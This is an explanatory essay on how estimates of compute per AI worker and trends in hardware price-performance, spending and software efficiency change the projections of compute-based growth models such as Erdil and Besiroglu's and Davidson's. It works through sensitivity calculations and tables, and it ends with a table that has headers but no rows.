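# How Compute per Worker and Hardware Trends Change Projections of AI-Driven Growth

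## From computer chips to AI workers: the quantities these models use

Compute-based growth models forecast the effect of artificial intelligence on economic output by estimating how many AI workers the world's computers could run. They combine an estimate of the computing power an AI needs to do one person's work with a standard model of how workers and machines produce goods. Researchers use them to study how fast the economy could grow once AI can do most jobs, and when that might happen. Nobody knows the computing power per worker to within a factor of ten, or how quickly hardware will keep getting cheaper. Changing either input can move a forecast by decades or barely affect it, depending on the model and the output being forecast.

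Computing work is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. Computing speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second. The figures are so large that modellers count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. *GATE* (2025), a growth model from the research institute Epoch AI, uses Nvidia's H100 as its benchmark chip. The H100 performs about 10¹⁵ (a million billion) FLOP/s and costs about $30,000.

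### Labour that investment can build

A textbook growth model has two main inputs, capital (machines, buildings) and labour. Savings can add to capital but not to labour, which slows growth. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use a version in which output depends on labour with an exponent of 0.7 and on capital with an exponent of 0.3. In this version, doubling capital alone raises output by only 23%, while doubling both inputs doubles output.

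An AI that does a person's work removes the limit that the supply of human workers puts on growth, because a firm can buy more of it. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the stock of AI workers grows each year by the money invested in AI divided by the cost of one AI worker, minus the part of the stock that wears out. These workers increase output, and some of the extra output pays for more of them. Economists call an input that can be built up this way "accumulable". Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* points out that companies can double their AI chips every year, while the human population cannot grow that fast. Land and natural resources may still limit output, and *GATE* has a separate input for things that investment cannot increase.

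### How many workers a stock of chips can run

A digital worker is the amount of AI labour that does the work of one person. It is a unit, like horsepower, so one AI system spread over a large data centre may amount to thousands of digital workers. Their number follows from four quantities:

digital workers = spending on compute × price-performance × software efficiency ÷ compute per worker

Price-performance is the computing power per dollar of hardware. Compute per worker, called the runtime requirement in some models, is the FLOP/s needed to run an AI that does the work of one person. Software efficiency is the useful work a program does per FLOP, relative to a base year. Physical compute multiplied by software efficiency gives effective compute, so the identity for the number of AI workers reduces to effective compute divided by compute per worker.

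Suppose a company spends $30 billion on H100s. It gets a million chips, or 10²¹ FLOP/s. If a worker takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the company can run a million digital workers. At 10¹⁶ it can run 100,000, and at 10¹⁴ it can run ten million. (These are round numbers, and they leave out electricity, buildings and the time that chips stand idle.)

Real estimates vary at least as widely. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's hardware could run about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. The calculation started from roughly 19 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). A person thinking at 380 words a minute uses about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which implies 80 million workers. But on software tasks that take people a known time, OpenAI's GPT-5 used between 800,000 and 8 million tokens for a day's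 worth of human work, which implies 2.4 to 24 million. Comparing the company's daily FLOP with a common estimate for the human brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, gives only about 100,000. All three calculations are for the same chips. The 7 million estimate also covers only tasks that AI could already do, so it is not a forecast of job losses.

A modeller has to state compute per worker using a fixed year's software. Otherwise, the model will count the same improvement twice, once as better software and once as a lower compute requirement. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) instead treats better algorithms as a reduction in the compute needed for each kind of work and includes no separate software term.

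Better software takes full effect sooner than better hardware because it improves every chip already in use, while better hardware helps only chips bought later. A tenfold jump in software efficiency would immediately multiply the AI workforce by ten, but the same jump in price-performance would take years to spread through the stock of chips, even though in *GATE* chips lose around 30% of their value a year.

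Compute per worker is an average over very different jobs. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) separates cognitive from physical work because perception and movement, though effortless for people, often take far more computation than mathematics and logic. In its model, if essential physical tasks need enough compute relative to the supply, people keep doing them for a long time, however cheap cognitive work becomes.

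### Training decides the tasks, running decides the numbers

The identity gives the number of AI workers but not their skills. Those come mainly from training, in which a developer adjusts an AI system's internal parameters using a huge body of data. A system needs to be trained only once, and the developer can then copy it onto as many chips as are available. Running the system, called inference, uses compute every time. So in these models, training compute largely determines which tasks AI can do, and the compute left for inference determines how many workers do them.

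The training requirement is the total FLOP needed to train an AI that can do all the tasks in question, using a stated year's algorithms. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson's (2023) best guess is 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, with very wide error bars. Full automation is the point at which AI could do every task the model counts, and Davidson counts only cognitive tasks. The FLOP gap is the number of orders of magnitude of effective training compute between an early stage of automation and full automation. Davidson's early stage is AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. His best guess for the gap is four orders of magnitude, which places the early stage at 10³² FLOP. In *GATE*, the share of automated tasks rises by the same amount with each order of magnitude across the gap, so with a gap of four,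 every tenfold increase in effective training compute automates another quarter of the tasks that people still did at the start.

An error in the estimate of compute per worker matters more when training requires less compute. If a developer spends 10³⁶ effective FLOP on training over one year, its chips deliver about 3 × 10²⁸ effective FLOP/s. At 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per worker, those chips could then run about three trillion digital workers. (Davidson, with somewhat different assumptions, gets about ten trillion.) If each worker needed a hundred times as much compute, there would still be 30 billion, more than the number of people alive. But if training took only 10³⁰ FLOP, the same calculation would give three million workers, so a tenfold error in either direction would matter a great deal.

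Within limits, developers can also use more running compute in place of training compute, by letting a smaller system think for longer or make many attempts. *GATE* assumes that increasing running compute by one to two orders of magnitude can replace about one order of magnitude of training compute. At the less favourable end of that range, a system trained on 10³⁰ FLOP can match one trained on 10³¹ FLOP if it uses a hundred times the compute on each task. This substitution brings automation sooner, but each AI worker needs far more compute to run.

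### Turning factors of ten into years

A doubling time is the number of years a quantity takes to double. Hold spending and software fixed for the moment, and let only price-performance improve. If compute per worker turns out ten times higher than expected, the same money runs a tenth of the workers, and price-performance has to rise tenfold to make up the difference. Ten is 2 to the power 3.32, so this takes 3.32 doublings:

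delay = 3.32 × doubling time, for each factor of ten

A tenfold error causes a delay of 8.3 years if the doubling time is 2.5 years, or 3.3 years if it is one year. A hundredfold error doubles the delay.

But spending and software also grow. Davidson writes the effective compute in the largest training run as software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent, and because the three multiply, their growth rates add. The same holds for the number of AIs the world can run. Davidson guesses that after investors "wake up" to AI, global spending on compute doubles every three years, price-performance doubles every three years at first, and software doubles every 2.2 years. Together, that is 0.33 + 0.33 + 0.45, or about 1.1 doublings a year. Dividing 3.32 doublings by 1.1 a year gives a delay of three years, instead of the ten years with hardware progress alone.

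The table applies those rates for software and spending to three paces of hardware progress. Each entry is the delay, in years, caused by a tenfold rise in compute per worker.

| Doubling time of price-performance | Only hardware improves | Hardware and software improve | Spending grows too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 10.0 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| 2.5 years | 8.3 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| 1 year | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.9 |

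The pace of hardware progress matters much less once the other two terms are growing. Going from a 2.5-year to a one-year doubling time shortens the delay by five years in the hardware-only column and by less than one in the last. Recent growth has been faster than any row here. According to a November 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, and at that pace a factor of ten means a delay of a year and a half. I would not rely on the last column for long forecasts, because spending cannot outgrow the economy forever. When spending levels off, the delay moves back towards the values in the columns to the left.

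An error in compute per worker changes the forecast by the same factor every year, whereas an error in the doubling time compounds. If the estimate of compute per worker is ten times too low, the forecast workforce is ten times too large both this year and in twenty years. If only hardware improves, doubling times of one year and 2.5 years give workforces that differ by a factor of ten after five and a half years and about 4,000 after twenty.

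### Level, growth rate and date

Gross world product is the value of everything the world produces in a year. A model can forecast its level, its growth rate, or the date when AI reaches full automation. Compute per worker affects each of these forecasts differently.

In Restrepo's model, once AI does all the work that growth depends on, output grows in the long run at the same rate as the world's stock of compute. If every kind of work needs ten times as much compute, a given stock of compute yields a tenth as much output, but the growth rate does not change. This result assumes that compute grows at a rate set outside the model. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, output funds the AI workers, so if each worker costs more, a dollar of investment adds fewer of them and growth slows.

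Explosive growth means growth of gross world product above 30% a year. A one-off rise in the level of output can produce it for a while. The possible size of that rise depends on the substitution parameter, ρ (rho), which measures how far plentiful output on some tasks can make up for scarce output on others. The further ρ falls below zero, the more the scarce tasks limit total output. If AI supplies unlimited labour for every task except a fraction f, and people move to the tasks that remain, output rises by a factor of (1/f)^(1 − 1/ρ) in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula. With a tenth of the tasks left to people and ρ at −1, output rises a hundredfold. That is growth of 58% a year if the rise is spread over ten years, or about 10% a year over fifty.

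In the same toy economy, compute per worker has little effect on output when people still do many of the tasks. Suppose AI does half the tasks, ρ stays at −1, and there are 100 digital workers for every person. Output is then 3.96 times its level before AI. If compute per worker rises tenfold, leaving only ten digital workers per person, output falls by 8%, to 3.64 times the pre-AI level. The loss is small because the tasks people do limit output, so extra AI labour on the other tasks adds little. Once AI can do every task, the same tenfold rise cuts output to about a ninth of what it would otherwise be.

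Davidson counts a task as one that AI could readily automate only if AI is capable of it and there is enough compute to run the copies needed. Full automation therefore arrives on the later of two dates, the date when AI has been trained to do every task and the date when there is enough compute to run it. The conversion of compute per worker into years applies to the second date. If the training date is later, a tenfold rise in compute per worker may not delay full automation at all.

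In Davidson's model, narrowing the FLOP gap while holding the training requirement fixed shortens the passage from 20% to 100% automation. But it also delays full automation, because AI that is good enough to speed up research appears later.

### Testing how far a result moves

One-at-a-time analysis changes a single parameter, holds the rest fixed, and measures how much the result changes. Davidson moved each parameter from a "conservative" value, which slows the transition to full automation, to an "aggressive" one, which speeds it up. The method is easy to follow, but it misses interactions between parameters. A tenfold rise in compute per worker causes a delay of 8.3 years if hardware doubles every 2.5 years and 3.3 years if it doubles every year, and an analyst who fixes the doubling time sees only one of those numbers.

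Monte Carlo analysis runs a model thousands of times with parameters drawn at random from their plausible ranges, which gives a spread of results. Davidson ran 10,000 simulations. Each parameter had a 50% chance of falling between its conservative value and the best guess, and a 50% chance of falling between the best guess and its aggressive value. Within each of these two ranges, equal ratios were generally equally likely. Some parameters were correlated, so a high training requirement tended to come with a wide FLOP gap. Davidson also redrew combinations that implied AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development, and this alone lowered the median FLOP gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3. Further analysis is needed to show which parameters caused the spread of results, and variance-based indices do this by dividing the spread among the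 parameters.

A parameter's rank depends on the range the analyst gives it. At a doubling time of 2.5 years, a workforce would take 25 years to grow a thousandfold through cheaper hardware alone. Varying compute per worker from a tenth of the central estimate to ten times it changes the result to between 17 and 33 years. Varying the doubling time from two to three years gives 20 to 30 years, so compute per worker ranks first. If better evidence narrows compute per worker to within a factor of three either way, its spread shrinks to eight years, and the doubling time ranks first with a spread of ten. Widening the doubling time's range to between one and three years would also reverse the original order, since its spread would then be twenty years.

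## How wide the plausible ranges for compute per worker and hardware prices are

Researchers estimate compute per worker in two ways, from the human brain and from the AI models that companies already run. The central estimates differ by a factor of about 60, and each could be off by a factor of ten or more. Hardware prices are easier to measure, but how fast they fall depends on which years, which chips and whose prices an analyst counts.

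### Estimates from the human brain

In 2020 Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing power would match the human brain. His best guess was 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the value that Erdil and Besiroglu use to price an AI worker. One of his methods counts the signals that pass between brain cells each second and allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He put the chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%. Because 10²¹ FLOP/s is closer to a ceiling than to an upper estimate, the range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ is more useful for a sensitivity test.

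A brain figure can mislead about AI in both directions. Carlsmith asked how much hardware would be enough given the right software, which may be very hard to write. With worse software, an AI could need far more. But an AI may also do a job without copying the brain. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, and a person's thinking amounts to about eight tokens a second. Keeping up with that person takes GPT-5 between 8 × 10¹¹ and 5 × 10¹² FLOP/s, at least 200 times less than Carlsmith's best guess. (Eight of GPT-5's tokens may of course be worth less than a second of human thought.)

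The brain estimate also isn't tied to the software of a particular year, so a modeller who uses it has to guess when algorithms will be as efficient as the brain. An error in that guess has the same effect as an error in the estimate.

### Estimates from running models

Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million digital workers assumes that OpenAI's chips deliver about 10²⁵ FLOP a day for running models. That is 1.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s per worker, averaged over the whole day. The 90% interval for the number of workers corresponds to a range of 4 × 10¹¹ to 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per worker. Epoch AI says that an estimate based on the brain's computing power gives a workforce 500 times smaller than its own, but the numbers in its post give a ratio of 60 or 70.

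Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use a benchmark of AI research tasks instead. Models working on those tasks for up to eight hours produced 500,000 tokens on average, which the researchers treat as one researcher's daily output, within a factor of ten either way. Epoch AI's central estimate implies 2.7 million tokens a day. If each token takes the same compute in both estimates, Chan and colleagues' figure comes to about 3 × 10¹² FLOP/s, with a range from 3 × 10¹¹ to 3 × 10¹³. This may be too low, because a model may not do as much in eight hours as an expert would.

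*Compute as People*, a newsletter post by caseymilkweed, uses a cruder calculation to equate half an hour on an H100 with an hour of expert labour. Epoch AI's numbers imply about 12 minutes on an H100 for the same hour of labour. The post relies on the same research benchmark as Chan and colleagues, so its estimate is not independent of theirs.

Even on known hardware, the number of AI workers that can run varies widely with what they are doing. Epoch AI calculates that the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second from a model like Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese system. The range is fortyfold because requests vary in length, and a model produces each token more slowly when its context includes a long document. The number of tokens needed also depends on the task. GPT-5 translates a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator's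 train of thought would fill, but it can use hundreds of thousands on a hard debugging problem.

The choice of model adds another factor of ten or more. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, project how many AI chips memory makers' shipments from 2025 through 2027 would allow. Running the most capable models nonstop, those chips could supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Running the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro, they could supply as many as 8 billion employees, or 11 to 57 times more hours. These are hours of activity, and an hour from the cheaper model may achieve less.

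The per-worker figures above count delivered FLOP, but most price data use rated chip speeds. Epoch AI assumes that utilisation, the share of rated speed that chips deliver when running models, is only 5% to 30%. A modeller who starts from rated speeds therefore needs to multiply compute per worker by roughly 3 to 20.

All the estimates from running models cover work that AI can already do, whereas growth models require a figure for an AI that can do nearly everything. Chan and colleagues explicitly assume that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's. If those systems need much larger models or much longer thinking, the cost could rise by orders of magnitude, and Carlsmith's upper value of 10¹⁷ is a reasonable allowance for that. The lower bound should be below the brain estimate's 10¹³, because current models already do some work with less compute. A test that uses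 both kinds of evidence should cover a range from about 4 × 10¹¹ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

### How quickly a dollar buys more computing

In 2022, the standard estimate was that hardware price-performance doubled about every 2.5 years, which means it improved tenfold about every 8.3 years. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, gives the same rate across chip generations since the early 2010s.

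Performance per dollar has risen faster in recent purchases. Epoch AI added up the performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 and divided it by what buyers paid, in constant dollars. The result grew by 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years and increases tenfold every 5.8 years (4.5 to 7.5 across the interval).

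Twelve quarters is a short record, and the growth was uneven. Price-performance rose 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A tenfold improvement would take 40 years at the first rate and 3.3 years at the second. The interval measures how well a smooth trend fits these quarters, not whether the period was typical, so the older 2.5-year doubling time still belongs in a sensitivity test as the slow case.

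**Number format.** Halving the number of binary digits, or bits, that a chip uses to store each number roughly doubles its speed. AI developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Going from 32 to 4 takes three halvings, which makes a chip about eight times faster. Spread over ten years, that would add 23% a year to any trend that counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Epoch AI's 49% excludes this gain because it multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, also excludes it, by holding the format at 16 bits, and finds that performance per chip grows 36% a year, before any change in price.

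There is little room left below 4 bits, so anyone who extends a historical FLOP/s trend that includes gains from smaller number formats is projecting an improvement that chipmakers have mostly used up. The H100's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is its speed with 16-bit numbers. It is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* measures the world's stock of chips at 8 bits. Compute per worker has to use the same format as the chips, or the number of workers will be wrong by a factor of two or more.

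**Purchase and rental prices.** The 49% figure uses the purchase price of the chip alone. An older Epoch AI series divides the price of an eight-chip server by eight, so it includes the cost of the rest of the server. A company that rents computing also pays for electricity, buildings and the owner's profit. Electricity should not change the trend much, because computation per watt and computation per dollar have improved at about the same rate. The owner's profit can change it, since rents may rise with demand even if the chips stay the same.

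Large cloud companies pay different prices for hardware than everyone else. Epoch AI estimates that in late 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivered 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100, while Nvidia's GB300 delivered 2.3 times. Google pays roughly what its chips cost to make, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit margin. The gap equals more than two years of progress at 49% a year, but an outside customer renting from Google would probably get only part of that advantage.

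AI chips need a fast type of memory made mostly by three companies, and in late 2025 a shortage of it was perhaps the tightest limit on chip production. Sellers can charge well above cost while supply is short, so price-performance could jump if the shortage ended, without any improvement in the chips. Epoch AI's series would show only part of that jump because it uses a single price for most chips throughout their time on sale.

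Shortages also weaken the assumption, made in most of the growth models, that a firm can turn any amount of money into AI workers at the going price. If memory makers cannot expand production quickly, doubling spending on chips may mainly raise chip prices. Li and Bye avoid this problem by starting from projected memory shipments instead of spending.

### Why total capacity grows so much faster

Total computing capacity has grown several times faster than price-performance, mostly because companies have spent more. According to Epoch AI's quarterly figures, performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold from the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025, while spending on AI chips rose 16-fold, from about $3.8 billion to $60 billion a quarter. Together, these increases raised the computing power sold per quarter about fortyfold. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about 75% of that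 increase.

Juniewicz and You reported in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, it grows tenfold in two and a half years. In 2023 it grew about sixfold, a rate that would produce tenfold growth in 15 months. Growth shows signs of slowing further, but Epoch AI finds these signs statistically insignificant and notes that they may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

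These figures cover new chips, but the number of AI workers depends on all the chips in use. Emberson earlier estimated, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, that this total had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or tenfold every 1.9 years. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will slow towards that rate, because recent purchases make up most of the chips in use.

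The nine-month doubling already includes growth in spending, so a modeller who used it as a price trend and then added spending growth would count the spending twice. A single company's computing power can also grow at a different rate from the world total. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic and OpenAI have added computing power faster than the world as a whole. They can do so only until they hold most of the world's computing power.

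*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) reports that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. At the lower rate, a tenfold increase takes 2.4 years instead of 1.5. The agent figure comes from an index that Li introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) to account for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. An agent working through a long task often waits for data to arrive from memory, and newer chips reduce the wait.

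By this measure, each FLOP/s of chip capacity could run, on average, about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. Compute per worker, measured in rated FLOP/s, therefore fell by almost half with no change in software. Epoch AI expects the growth in agent capacity to slow, so 4.6-fold is a poor rate to extend over many years. But it shows that a forecast based on FLOP/s alone can badly underestimate what new hardware adds.

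### How fast software improves

Software efficiency has improved faster than hardware prices have fallen on every recent measure, though researchers disagree about the rate. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability halves every 4.5 months, a 6.3-fold efficiency gain each year.

For running models, the evidence comes mainly from prices. Chan and colleagues also cite a finding that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level and the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses a larger set of prices and finds a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Cheaper hardware and competition between sellers account for part of this. Dividing by hardware progress of 49% a year leaves a fall of 3.4- to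 6.7-fold, which still includes the effect of competition. Using open models, the paper estimates that better algorithms alone cut the price about threefold a year, or tenfold every 2.1 years.

Even threefold a year is much faster than Davidson's assumption of a doubling every 2.2 years, or tenfold every 7.3 years. There are reasons not to extrapolate the measured rates far into the future. A small model can match a large one on a benchmark and still be a worse worker, and developers may tune models to well-known tests. Chan and colleagues also point out that progress must eventually reach computational and physical limits, though nobody knows how far away those are.

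### Ranges for a sensitivity test

In the table, the figures in brackets are the years needed for a factor of ten. For the growth rates, "factor spanned" is the ratio of the high case to the low case after five years, and this ratio is squared after ten. The last column shows how long price-performance growing at 49% a year would take to make up the factor spanned. Central values for the combined range and for software are rough midpoints. The low rate for total capacity is the growth in new sales.

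| Quantity | Low | Central | High | Factor spanned | Equivalent in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per worker, from the brain (FLOP/s) | 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁷ | 10,000 | 23 |
| Compute per worker, from models run in 2025 (FLOP/s) | 4 × 10¹¹ | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 750 | 17 |
| Compute per worker, both combined (FLOP/s) | 4 × 10¹¹ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁷ | 250,000 | 31 |
| Price-performance, growth per year | 1.32× (8.3) | 1.49× (5.8) | 1.66× (4.5) | 3.2 | 3 |
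| Total computing capacity, growth per year | 2.5× (2.5) | 2.6× (2.4) | 3.3× (1.9) | 4 | 3.5 |
| Software efficiency, growth per year | 3× (2.1) | 4.4× (1.6) | 6.3× (1.2) | 40 | 9 |

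## Erdil and Besiroglu: growth as a function of the cost of an AI worker

The plausible range for compute per worker spans a factor of 250,000, and Erdil and Besiroglu's 2023 model is the simplest way to see how this affects economic growth. They assume that AI able to do any job already exists and that technology stays constant. Growth then depends on two numbers, the share of output that people save and the cost of a digital worker.

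### Deriving the growth rate

Output (Y) comes from labour (L, people and digital workers together) and capital (K):

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

A is productivity, the output that a given mix of labour and capital yields. People save a fraction s of output and invest it. A share q of the investment buys digital workers at a cost of c dollars each, and the rest buys ordinary capital. Each year therefore adds s × q × Y ÷ c workers and s × (1 − q) × Y dollars of capital, if nothing wears out. In steady growth the two stocks grow at the same rate, which fixes the number of workers per dollar of capital at q ÷ (c × (1 − q)). Putting that ratio back into the equations gives

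growth = s × A × q^0.7 × (1 − q)^0.3 × c^(−0.7)

Growth is fastest at q = 0.7, where the two q terms multiply to 0.54. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate A from the US economy in 2019, when about 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital produced $20 trillion of output. This makes A about 2,337, so

growth ≈ 1,262 × s × c^(−0.7)

If digital workers become ten times more expensive, a dollar buys a tenth as many of them but just as much machinery as before. Growth therefore falls by a factor of 10^0.7, or about five, instead of ten. Doubling the saving rate doubles growth, which is the same effect as cutting the cost of a digital worker by a factor of 2.7.

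Setting growth to at least 30% gives the paper's threshold for explosive growth:

cost per worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

An economy that saves 10% of its output needs workers at $5,600 or less. At a 20% saving rate the limit is $15,000, and at 40% it is about $40,000. Above $150,000, even an economy that saved everything would fall short. (These are continuous growth rates, and 30% compounds to 35% over a full year. If explosive growth means output 30% above the previous year's, the cost limits are about a fifth higher.)

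### Ten times more compute, or ten times less

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the cost of an AI worker by combining Carlsmith's best guess for the brain's compute, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, with hardware that performs 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a year per dollar spent. A worker needs about 3 × 10²² FLOP a year, so it costs roughly $15,000. That is right at the limit for a 20% saving rate, which Western countries have historically achieved and several East Asian countries have far exceeded.

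If an AI worker needs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, it costs $150,000 and growth drops to 6%. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, it costs $1,500 and growth is 150%, which multiplies output by about 4.5 every year when compounded continuously. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that explosive growth looks unlikely if a worker needs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s at the hardware prices of the time.

These are long-run rates, and the economy would start far from steady growth. If a digital worker costs $15,000, steady growth requires one worker for every $6,400 of ordinary capital, whereas the United States had one for every $390,000 in 2019. It would need 11 billion digital workers to reach the new ratio with its existing capital. While labour is that scarce, each extra worker adds a lot to output, and the same equations give growth of 73% a year at the start. If a worker costs $150,000, the starting rate is 8%. Growth is therefore almost inversely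 proportional to the cost of a worker at first, and the exponent of 0.7 applies only later.

The $15,000 figure is too high because it ignores the extra hours a chip can run. A person works about 2,000 hours a year, while a chip can run for 8,760. If a brain's worth of computing does an hour of human work in an hour, the same hardware can replace about four people, which cuts the cost per AI worker to about $3,400 and raises long-run growth to 85%.

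### Recomputing the cost with current chip prices

The paper bases its hardware figure on an H100 rated at 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, running at 40% of that speed for three years, with a price of $30,000 and an energy bill of another $30,000. Such a chip performs 5 × 10²² FLOP a year, or 1.7 × 10¹⁸ per dollar of purchase price. This is close to the paper's figure, but including the energy bill halves the result. The $30,000 energy bill is far too high, because a 700-watt chip uses about 18,000 kilowatt-hours in three years, which costs around $2,000 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

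The paper's speed for the H100 is also too high. Epoch AI's price data imply that the chip performs 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, half the paper's figure. The higher figure appears to assume that the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zeros. With the lower speed and no energy bill, an AI worker in 2023 cost $37,500, and growth at a 20% saving rate would have been 16%.

Compute has since become cheaper. The average dollar spent on chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second, or 1.75 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s at 8 bits. At 40% utilisation, an AI worker costs $14,300 and growth is 31%. The paper's figure of $15,000 is therefore about right for late 2025, though it was too low for the paper's own year. If compute per dollar improved by 49% over another year, the cost would fall to $9,600 and growth would rise to 41%.

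Utilisation matters as much as the choice of chip. Epoch AI assumes 5% to 30% utilisation for running models. With the same chips, an AI worker costs $114,000 at 5% utilisation and $19,000 at 30%, which gives growth of 7% and 25% respectively. With Google's TPU v6e at 40% utilisation, the cost is $5,600 and growth is 60%, but only at the price Google itself pays.

The formula is uninformative at both ends of the range for compute per worker. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and late-2025 prices, growth is about 1%, less than rich countries already achieve without digital workers. At the 1.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s implied by OpenAI's token output, a worker costs around $240 and growth exceeds 500%, which would multiply output more than 200-fold in a year. No economy could build factories, power lines or chips that fast, so something other than compute per worker would limit growth in this range.

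### How long cheaper hardware takes to make up the difference

With the exponent of 0.7, a fivefold increase in growth, from 6% to 30%, requires a tenfold fall in the cost of an AI worker. If hardware prices halve every 2.5 years, the rate Erdil and Besiroglu cite, this takes 8.3 years.

That answer is approximate because the growth formula assumes a constant cost. When the cost is falling, a fixed budget buys more workers every year, which adds growth that the formula leaves out. The last column below comes from solving the two investment equations year by year, starting from the US workforce and capital of 2019, with a 20% saving rate, workers at $150,000, and 70% of investment going to AI.

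| Time for hardware prices to halve | Years to reach 30% growth, from the formula | Years, solved year by year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| 1.7 years (the trend since 2023) | 5.8 | 4.1 |
| 2.5 years | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| 4 years | 13.3 | 11.6 |

Better software shortens the wait further. If algorithms improve threefold a year, as in *The Price of Progress*, and hardware improves 49% a year, the cost would fall tenfold in about 18 months. This assumes that the same gains apply to AI that can do every job.

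The wait also overlaps with the time needed to develop such AI. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if capable AI is 10 to 20 years away, hardware will be one or two orders of magnitude cheaper by then. Even with a tenfold error in compute per worker, growth would then be at or above 30% from the start. The error matters most if AI that can do any job arrives soon.

Holding productivity (A) constant is a cautious choice. Growth is proportional to A, so doubling A would double growth at any given cost. In another version of the model, output also pays for research that raises A. Erdil and Besiroglu use a published estimate of how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and conclude that growth would keep accelerating as long as doubling both labour and capital raises output by at least 60%. In that version, a high cost per worker slows the acceleration at first but doesn't prevent it.

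### Wear, building time and robots

In deriving their threshold, Erdil and Besiroglu assume that chips and machines wear out at rates far below 30% a year. If both wore out at 30%, growth would fall by 30 percentage points, to zero in the central case. They reply that doubling the saving rate to 40% would restore the lost growth. That is correct, but the result would then require a saving rate seen mainly in East Asia rather than an ordinary Western one.

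Chips probably do wear out faster than buildings. If 30% of digital workers and 5% of other capital wear out each year, and investment is split to maximise growth, the central case gives 10% growth instead of 30%. Explosive growth then requires digital workers to cost about $7,000 each. The result also becomes much more sensitive to compute per worker. If compute per worker slightly more than doubles, growth stops because all investment goes to replacing worn-out capital.

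A 30% rate may be too high. It is roughly the rate at which chips lose market value in *GATE*, but an older chip loses value partly because better ones exist, and it can still run as many workers as before. Recent rents have not fallen as expected. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), a Korean news report, puts the rent for an H100 at $3.28 an hour in September 2026, four years after the chip's launch and up 22% from a month earlier. The report attributes the increase to a shortage of newer chips, so the increase is weak evidence of how long an H100 will be worth running once that shortage ends.

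Construction delays, by contrast, make growth less sensitive to compute per worker. In an appendix, Erdil and Besiroglu let investment lag behind saving and find that a lag of a few years might cut growth to about 60% of the simple formula's value. They treat this as a small correction, which is fair for the central case, but a lag reduces fast growth much more than slow growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the time to build a gigawatt-scale data centre at about two years. With a two-year average lag in Erdil and Besiroglu's equation, a tenfold cut in compute per worker raises growth threefold, from 21% to 65%, instead of fivefold without the lag.

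The $15,000 covers only computing, and an AI worker that lifts or welds also needs a robot. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a price of about $100,000 for an industrial robot, from a 2015 source, and expect it to fall as production grows. If every AI worker needed a robot at that price, growth would be 7%, and making the computing ten times cheaper would raise it only to 8%. If one in ten needed a robot, growth would be 21%.

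The table applies each of these changes separately to the central case, with a 20% saving rate.

| Compute per worker | Paper's formula | Workers wear out at 30% a year, other capital at 5% | Two-year investment lag | A $100,000 robot for every worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
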